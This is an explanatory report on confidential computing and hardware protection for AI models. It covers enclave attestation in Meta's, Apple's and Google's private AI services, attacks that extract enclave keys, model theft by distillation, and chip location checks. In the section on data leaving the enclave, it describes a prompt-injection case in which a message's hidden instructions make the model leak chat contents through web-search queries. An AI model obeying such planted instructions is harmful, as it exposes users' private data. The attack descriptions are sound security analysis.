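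1. Before any request arrives, a server starts a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The whole virtual machine is the enclave. A small security processor on the AMD chip computes a measurement, or short fingerprint, of its start-up code. That code checks the fingerprint of each further piece of software before loading it.
2. Anna's phone contacts the server and sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
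3. Software in the enclave makes a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, the version numbers of the chip's built-in software, and fingerprints that tie the report to the public key and the nonce. The signing key is unique to that chip.
4. The phone checks the signature against a chain of AMD certificates, which ends in a root key stored in the app. It also checks that the nonce is its own, that the versions are recent enough, and that the software appears in a public log kept by the internet company Cloudflare.
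5. If every check passes, the phone sets up an encrypted connection that only the holder of the enclave's private key can complete, and sends the messages.
6. The enclave decrypts them, has the model write a summary, encrypts the summary for Anna's phone and deletes the messages.

The report has to include the public key because an attacker between the phone and the server could otherwise pass on a real enclave's report with the attacker's own key. The nonce prevents attackers from reusing old reports. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system and found that the reports had no nonce. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed this before launch.

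### Who still has to be trusted

Anna doesn't have to trust the server's main operating system, the other programs on the machine, or a Meta administrator who logs in remotely. She still has to trust several parties:

- AMD and NVIDIA, which design the chips, write their built-in software and hold the keys that vouch for them.
- The people who wrote the software inside the enclave. They include Meta's engineers and the many outside contributors to the Linux operating system.
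- Anyone who can physically touch the server.
- Cloudflare, which could sign a log entry and hide it from researchers.
- The maker of the app that checks the report, which is Meta again. A dishonest update could simply skip the checks.

Meta also sends requests through an outside relay that hides Anna's network address. If the relay conspired with Meta, Meta might be able to work out which requests were hers, though it still could not read them.

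The list can be longer for a company that rents an enclave from a cloud provider. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, points out that providers often put their own start-up code inside the customer's virtual machine, and that the attestation report may not cover all of it.

### Enclaves before 2020

In 2017 Stoica and colleagues named two examples of enclaves, Intel's SGX and ARM's TrustZone. SGX hid part of a program's code and data even from a compromised operating system, and it supported remote attestation. TrustZone has no built-in way to attest code to a remote user, so it would not have been enough for a query like Anna's. Some cloud companies were also starting to offer servers in locked vaults that staff entered by fingerprint or iris scan.

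In principle, the rival banks that wanted to pool their fraud records could have trained a model on the combined records inside an enclave. But few machines had enclaves, some data could not legally be moved, and the enclaves were small. The first generation of SGX protected about 128 megabytes of memory, while the weights of the image classifier VGG16 take up 552 megabytes at four bytes each. No GPU or other specialised AI chip on the market had an enclave.

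The Berkeley researchers therefore proposed running a small part of an AI system's code inside the enclave and the rest outside, with cryptography to protect the data the outside code handled. A small enclave program is easier to check for errors, and the outside code could use GPUs. They also wanted tools to verify that the code inside didn't leak anything.

In 2018 Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh of Stanford built a system of this kind called Slalom. The enclave computes the ReLUs and hands the weighted sums, which take most of the time, to an ordinary GPU. To hide the data, the enclave adds a random number to each value before sending it. Suppose the value is 7, the random number is 61 and the weight is 3, with arithmetic modulo 100. The enclave sends 68, and the GPU returns 3 × 68 = 204, which becomes 4. The enclave has already computed 3 × 61 = 183, which becomes 83. It subtracts 83 from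 4 to get −79, which becomes 21, the value of 3 × 7. It also checks the GPU's matrix multiplications with the same kind of random test used in proofs of inference.

Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many images per second as a network running entirely inside the enclave, and 6 to 20 times as many when it only checked the GPU's work and did not hide the data. The GPU could see the weights, so Slalom protected the user's data but not the model. The enclave also had to do its share of the multiplications on random numbers in advance, which shortened the wait for an answer but did not remove the work.

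Myelin, another system from 2018, did all its computation inside an SGX enclave. Brundage and colleagues reported that training ResNet-32, a small image classifier, took 12.9 minutes per pass through the training data, compared with 12.3 on the same kind of processor without protection. The finished model was 90.8 per cent accurate instead of 92.4. Myelin also used differential privacy, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy. The slowdown was only 5 per cent relative to an ordinary processor, but most developers were already training on much faster GPUs, so the gap with usual practice was larger.

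Graviton, a 2018 design by Stavros Volos, Kapil Vaswani and Rodrigo Bruno, put the enclave on the GPU. It needed small hardware changes, which they emulated in software on existing NVIDIA chips. Programs ran 17 to 33 per cent slower, mainly because data travelling to and from the GPU had to be encrypted. No such chip was on sale, and two years later Brundage and colleagues still listed the lack of enclaves on specialised AI chips as the main problem. They also warned that each new chip design would need its own investment in security.

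Enclaves on ordinary processors had also turned out to be breakable. In August 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, a side-channel attack on SGX. To save time, a processor often starts working with data before it has finished checking whether the program may read it. If the program may not, the processor discards the work, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory, and an attacker can detect them by timing later operations. Foreshadow used these traces to read secrets from enclaves, including the keys that Intel's own enclaves used to sign attestation reports.

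Anyone with such a key could sign a report for any code on any machine. To protect owners' privacy, SGX reports at that time did not identify the chip that signed them, so one compromised machine cast doubt on all the others. Intel released updates that fixed the vulnerability. Brundage and colleagues knew of such attacks but still argued that defeating an enclave would take "relatively extreme measures". Foreshadow is a counterexample, since it required only software.

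### Enclaves on AI chips

NVIDIA announced the H100, its first AI chip with confidential computing, in 2022. NVIDIA sells enough chips to spread the cost of designing the security features, which many smaller chip makers could not do.

The H100 works with an enclave on the main processor. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its built-in software and measures what it has loaded. The virtual machine in the enclave requests a signed report of these measurements, compares it with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and shuts down if they don't match. The two chips then set up an encrypted channel for all data they exchange. The GPU also locks its debugging connections, which a dishonest operator could use to read data.

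Inside the GPU, the model works on decrypted numbers at full speed. Most of the delay comes from the channel, so the percentage slowdown is smaller for longer jobs. If the channel adds 30 milliseconds, a 0.6-second request becomes 5 per cent slower and a 6-second request 0.5 per cent slower. In 2024 a team that included staff of Phala, a company that offers confidential GPU computing, measured the effect on language models with up to 70 billion weights. The slowdown was below 7 per cent for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest model and longest texts. Phala had a commercial interest in a low figure, but the result fits the way the system works. Fully cryptographic methods would make a 70-billion-weight model thousands of times slower.

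Some data remains exposed to anyone who can tap the hardware. The H100 doesn't encrypt data in its own memory, which sits in the same sealed package as the processor, or data sent over the links between GPUs. Meta argues that the memory and the links both carry data too fast to intercept easily, and notes that nobody sells equipment for tapping the links. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt data on the links.

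### Private AI services

Apple was the first large company to build a consumer AI service around these ideas. *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, describes servers with Apple's own chips that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, so even Apple's staff can't see a request while fixing a fault. A user's device encrypts each request for particular servers and won't send one to any server whose software isn't in a public log.

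Apple's threat model includes attackers with physical access. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it with a tamper switch, then checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. To limit the damage if an attacker still breaks into a server, Apple uses what it calls target diffusion, in which requests carry nothing that identifies the user and only a small subset of servers can decrypt each one.

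Suppose there are 10,000 servers, an attacker controls 5, and each request is readable by 20 chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 is compromised is:

1 − (1 − 5/10,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.01

The attacker could therefore open about 1 per cent of the requests but couldn't choose whose, which makes the attack an inefficient way to spy on a particular person. This limit protects the public less well, because someone who sends 100 requests has about a 63 per cent chance that the attacker could open at least one.

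In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software can run. It records every machine in a public-style ledger that outsiders cannot secretly rewrite, and attestation of any component that could leak user data relies on chips from at least two independent makers. Apple also inspects and restricts the software outside the enclave, to avoid depending on confidential computing alone. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during the summer.

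Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Gemini models. The servers that receive requests use AMD enclaves, but the models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which have different protections that Google considers comparable to an enclave's. The user's device checks the attestation of only the first server, and each server then checks the next. If any server skips its check, the device won't detect it.

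| Service | Announced | Chips | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | June 2024 | Apple's own; since 2026 also Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Every production version of the software, and some source code |
| Meta, Private Processing | April 2025 | AMD and NVIDIA | Programs, which Meta releases to eligible researchers; fingerprints of the models and system prompts |
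| Google, Private AI Compute | November 2025 | AMD and Google | Fingerprints of the programs, and a summary of an outside audit; inspection of the attestation evidence was still only planned |

ANSSI is sceptical of services like these. It argues that the provider keeps full control of a "confidential service" and users can never meaningfully attest it, so they should be as cautious with it as with an ordinary one. Public logs partly address this objection. Users' devices connect only to Apple servers running logged software, so if Apple ran a version that copied people's requests, it would have to log that version, and researchers could find the copying code. But Apple may take up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, and the protection depends on somebody examining it. In late 2025, Google's service was closer to ANSSI's description.

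### Eavesdropping on encrypted memory

An enclave's data doesn't all fit on the processor, so the processor encrypts the data and stores it in the server's ordinary memory chips. In 2025 researchers published several attacks on this step, all of which place a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The best known is TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built the equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

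The encryption is vulnerable because it is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same memory address always produces the same scrambled block. Suppose a bank's enclave writes "approved" or "refused" to the same address for every loan applicant. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the blocks but sees that only two ever appear. If the eavesdropper applies for a loan and is refused, they learn which block means "refused" and can then read everyone else's result. TEE.fail used the same principle to recover the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With these keys, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports, and they ran programs on unprotected GPUs while still passing NVIDIA's attestation check. They also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

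Another attack, Battering RAM, uses the interposer to make two addresses refer to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to deterministic encryption.

Older versions of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because their encryption mixed in a value that changed with every write. Storing that value as an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block takes an extra 125 gigabytes per terabyte of memory, and the processor has to read and protect the counters too. The older versions supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel dropped the changing value when it raised the limit to a terabyte for servers. It told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so the affected processors will remain vulnerable.

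The chip makers replied that physical attacks are outside their threat model. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. Intel repeated its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and it advises users to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Recent Intel processors also offer a stronger memory mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM.

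This reply is accurate, since both companies had stated the limit years before. But the limit is a problem for customers who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting a cloud provider, because the provider's staff are best able to install an interposer. ANSSI concludes that the technology isn't secure enough against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. It recommends that users worried about such attacks choose a provider they trust or run their own machines, and use enclaves as an extra layer of protection.

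How much the attacks matter depends on where the machine is. Some cryptocurrency networks let anyone join with a home computer that produces a valid attestation. In one of them, Secret, every computer's enclave held the same master key. Chuang and colleagues broke a single computer and got the key to the whole network, which had a market value of $57 million. In a guarded data centre, an attacker needs an accomplice on the staff and must avoid being noticed. Some networks have since begun checking that a processor is in a known data centre or on an approved list.

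### From a valid report to safe data

Anna's phone checks a signature and some fingerprints before it accepts an attestation report. Whether her messages are safe also depends on further assumptions, and researchers have found cases where most of these assumptions fail.

A valid signature is useful only if nobody has copied the chip's signing key. The Foreshadow and TEE.fail attacks both copied such keys from Intel chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a way to extract a permanent secret from AMD's Milan server processors using only software. AMD builds each signing key from this secret and the version numbers of the chip's built-in software. If an attacker steals only a signing key, a software update makes it obsolete by producing a new one. But an attacker with the permanent secret can compute the key for any version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet, and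 so forge a report that shows a fully updated machine.

Meta limits the damage by accepting only processors on a published list, so an attacker would have to steal a key from a listed server rather than a home computer. Meta assumes that defeating its attestation would require its hardware vendors to collude, and it excludes such collusion from its threat model. The Milan attack and TEE.fail show that someone with access to a server may be able to defeat attestation without any vendor's help.

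Anna also has to assume that the manufacturer is honest. AMD could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, and someone could use it to sign reports for a fake enclave. A government could order the company to do this for one investigation, or a spy in its supply chain could copy the keys. A manufacturer that routinely certified fake keys would risk its business if caught, but a single secret order might never come to light. The chip makers and Meta treat this as out of scope. Apple's requirement of two independent makers is an improvement because an attacker would have to corrupt both. This requirement matters most where the provider also makes the chips, as Google does for its TPUs and Apple did for its original servers.

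Even a genuine report from an uncompromised chip covers only what the chip measured. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious, and some involved data the chip had not measured. For example, the virtual machine read a settings file after the measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have added a line to the file that made the system load malicious code, and the phone would still have received the expected fingerprint. The chip also didn't measure the tables that describe the computer's hardware to the operating system, so an attacker could have added a fake device with permission to read the enclave's memory. Meta fixed both gaps. By launch it had fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four, and it gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were minor.

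A side channel can leak data from an enclave even when its code works correctly. AMD excludes some timing attacks from the protection it offers and leaves software developers to guard against them. Encrypted traffic can also reveal information through its size. If a model that screens messages for signs of illness sends a longer reply when it finds some, anyone watching the network could learn about a user's health without decrypting anything. Meta says it designed its system to hide such differences from its own staff.

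The measured code must also be safe, which a fingerprint can't show because it only identifies the code. Stoica and colleagues warned in 2017 that compromised code inside an enclave can leak whatever it decrypts. Formal verification would give a stronger reason to trust the code, but these enclaves contain a Linux system with millions of unverified lines. Outside researchers can inspect Meta's programs, but not its models or the instructions it gives them.

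Data can also leave the enclave by design. When an AI feature needs current information, the model in Meta's enclave writes a search query based on the conversation and sends it unencrypted through Meta's servers to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each prompt. It doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can see the queries or turn web search off. Web search shares data with outsiders, although Meta states in its list of threats that prompt injection can't expose messages because its features don't do this. A stranger's message could contain hidden instructions to put part of a user's chat into a query, and 500 characters is enough for an address and several card numbers.

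## Hardware limits on copying and using a model

The enclaves that handle Anna's messages protect a user from whoever runs the server. Similar hardware could instead limit what the holder of a chip or a model can do with it. The holder is then the attacker in the threat model. The owner of a restricted chip can take it apart in private, and AMD and Intel don't promise that their enclaves will withstand physical attacks.

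### The proposals of 2018 and 2020

The 2018 report on malicious use suggested several security features for AI chips:

- A limit on copying. Nobody could copy a trained model off the chip without first deleting the original. The number of copies would stay fixed, which would matter if the model could do great harm in the wrong hands.
- Access limits and audits in the hardware, which would apply whatever software the operator installed.
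- Tamper-proof construction, an idea from cryptography. Such a chip shows when someone has interfered with it, or has a layout too obscure to study. A thief could not use a stolen chip to duplicate the model on it.

A tamper-proof chip could also let an organisation commit to a rule it can't later drop. Suppose a company promises a regulator that its medical model will log every answer. With ordinary software, the company could turn the logging off after an inspection. If the logging is enforced by a chip that stops working when anyone interferes with it, the regulator has to trust the chip's maker but not the company.

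The 2018 report identified no secure processor made specifically for AI, and it noted that secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues saw particular promise in guaranteeing that a model will never leave a given chip, which remote attestation would prove to outsiders. With that guarantee, a developer could rent a model to a hospital on a chip that runs it but never releases the weights.

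### Moving a model without copying it

Banks already protect small secrets in this way. A hardware security module creates a cryptographic key, uses it internally and never outputs it. The same approach could protect a model, because encrypted weights are useless without their key. Anyone could copy the encrypted file, and the chip would have to guard only the key. To move a model from chip A to chip B under the 2018 rule:

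1. Chip B sends an attestation report, which proves that it enforces the same rule.
2. Chip A sends the key in a locked form. Chip B can unlock it only with a signed receipt from A.
3. Chip A erases its own key and signs the receipt.
4. Chip B checks the receipt and unlocks the key.

The two chips can never run the model at the same time. If the receipt gets lost on the way, A can send it again. But if A breaks down after erasing its key and before sending the receipt, the model is gone.

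Large models don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs at least 13 NVIDIA H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A popular service also runs many copies at once, and a training run can occupy thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The guarantee would therefore have to cover an approved group of chips and the links between them. If every chip in the group holds the same key, breaking one exposes the whole model, just as breaking one computer exposed the Secret network.

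A strict rule against copying a model would also forbid the backups that training depends on. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Without backups, the first broken chip could have destroyed the model. A looser rule might allow backups that can be decrypted only when three of five officials combine their parts of a key, but then protection against copying would depend on those officials as well as on the chip.

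An insider who can change the approved software is harder to stop, because a version that exports the weights would still pass attestation. For its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. To ease the conflict, RAND proposes an interface that lets researchers work with the weights but not copy them. It also warns that a single less secure copy elsewhere can undo all the other precautions.

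To slow theft, RAND suggests a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A group of chips that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. At that limit, a thief would need 289 days to extract a terabyte of weights, even using the whole connection. But a thief who controlled 1,000 such groups, each leaking a different part, would need only seven hours. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

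### Copying a model through its answers

A rival who trains a copy on a model's answers never has to touch the chip. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, first showed how cheap this could be on commercial services. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which computes a confidence p from the inputs x, the weights w and a constant b:

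p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),  so  w·x + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

Every answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants on income and debt. An applicant with 0 for both gets a confidence of 0.269, so b is −1. Raising income to 1 gives 0.731, so the weight for income is 2. Raising debt to 1 instead gives 0.018, so the weight for debt is −3. Three queries are enough to copy the whole model, and a model with d inputs takes d + 1.

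Copying a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of questions, requires another method. Confidence values often differ between paths through the tree, so an attacker can change one feature of an input at a time and see when the path changes. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, a smaller machine-learning service, then attacked them. Every copy in the table agreed with its target on all the inputs they tested.

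| Service | Kind of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 11 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

At BigML's prices, the largest of these attacks would have cost between 40 cents and $20. When given only labels, without confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues could still copy several kinds of model. Their copies matched the originals on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

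Nobody can solve for a large language model's weights this way, although a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models in 2024 for less than $20. Competitors instead use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. The copy has different weights but learns some of the same skills. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

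Distillation had become common in China by 2025. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In another paper, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

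Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes copying on a much larger scale. The company attributed more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, no more than a keen customer might make. A cap on queries per account, one of the measures RAND recommends, would therefore have done little. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

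In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later that year, and R1 had already come out in January. Anthropic's evidence is more specific because it matched request data to named companies' staff and infrastructure, though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

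Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, data and model design. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still takes computing power. Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique.

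The three agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Honest customers suspected by mistake could also receive altered answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct copying easier to stop than buying conversations that other people have already had with a model. No chip can prevent either method, because an answer has to leave the chip to be useful to a customer.

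### How well developers guard their weights

Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker far more than copying the model from its answers. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief can also remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. At least one leading model had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

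Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct ways to steal weights. RAND sorted defences into five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it. The first two are for amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The other three are:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
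|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guarded data centres; restricted interfaces to the weights; approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing; logs protected in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; formally verified hardware for key components |

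In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as a next step, though it was not yet ready for everyday use. Some of them thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

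The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. Anthropic, for instance, limits how fast data can leave its systems, but it uses network settings rather than the hardware that SL4 requires. The commentary also lists lapses at the company, including one in April 2026, when outsiders reached the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. A chip that prevents copying would not have helped, because the outsiders did not need to copy the weights to reach the model.

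Anthropic describes its weights as highly protected against most attackers, but won't promise a particular level of protection against future ones. It aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the industry, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

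SL3 may also protect less than it did in 2024, because RAND defined its levels by what attackers could do then. AI systems can now break into a hardened test network for a few hundred dollars, which may give criminals abilities that only states used to have. Hardware that protects weights also leaves know-how exposed, since someone can pass on a valuable training method in a short conversation or learn it from a glimpse of a screen, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

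### Chips that check their location or licence

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024. A chip that could prove its location would make smuggling easier to detect.

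The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so for a round trip of t milliseconds the distance d is at most:

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. Slow connections can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. The method is too coarse to settle cases near a border. It also fails if someone copies the chip's signing key and uses it to answer from a computer in Singapore. The TEE.fail attack copied signing keys from processors.

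A licence check would make a chip slow down or stop when its permit runs out, until its owner loads a new one. In designs that researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security published in early 2024, an authority signs a permit for one chip and a set amount of computing, say 1,000 hours. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works, without needing an internet connection. The authority can refuse to renew a smuggled chip's permit, but an attacker who resets the counter or steals the authority's signing key can keep the chip running indefinitely. RAND's researchers also proposed chips that communicate at full speed only within a small fixed group, so that a buyer could run models but not link thousands of chips to train a large model.

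NVIDIA has already tried limiting what its customers do with their chips. In 2021 it slowed cryptocurrency mining on some gaming GPUs so that more of them would reach gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one GPU model, and by May 2022 miners could bypass the limit completely. A purpose-built security feature would be stronger, but it would also face attackers with more money.

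### Laws and chip makers

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law. Sellers would also have to report diverted chips. That July the Trump administration's AI plan recommended exploring location checks.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against compulsory controls in August 2025, saying that hackers and hostile states will exploit any switch built into a chip for a government. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a way to listen in. Within a year, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access. Days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese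 market. In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built location software that customers could choose to install. The software could help owners find stolen chips, but smugglers would not install it.

Laws on the weights themselves mostly require plans and reports, not particular hardware. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a national law that would count any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. RAND outlines four ways to hold developers to a standard: government enforcement, authorisation for federal contracts, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with government support.

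### The case for hardware limits, and the case against

Supporters of hardware limits make two main arguments. The first is that software has too many flaws to keep out a capable state, and a leak can't be undone, so the last barrier against theft should be hardware that won't release a model's weights even to an intruder with an administrator's password. The second is that hardware limits would make agreements verifiable. If two governments promised to cap the size of their training runs, each would suspect the other of cheating. Chips that count their own computations and sign the total could provide evidence without inspectors having to read anyone's weights or data.

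Opponents argue that any chip someone other than its owner can control has a backdoor. If a hospital's chips need a monthly permit, the hospital could lose its diagnostic software when the issuer is hacked or goes bankrupt. A location check also tells the manufacturer, and any government that can compel it, where customers keep their machines. Honest buyers would pay for features that mainly restrict smugglers, and might turn to a foreign supplier whose chips lack those features. According to the 2018 report, some workshop participants considered central control of AI services the biggest threat from AI. Whoever issues the permits would have similar power over everyone who needs the chips.

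The case for using chips to prevent theft is stronger than the case for using them to restrict an unwilling owner, because an owner who fears theft wants the protection, pays for it and guards the building. An agreement between rival states also needs a chip that both trust, and the 2018 report warned that manufacturers can undermine the security of their own hardware. China's questions to NVIDIA show how little one side trusts a chip made by the other. Apple's approach of requiring attestation from two independent makers might help if one maker came from each state, but each state would still have to let the other's component into its most sensitive data centres.
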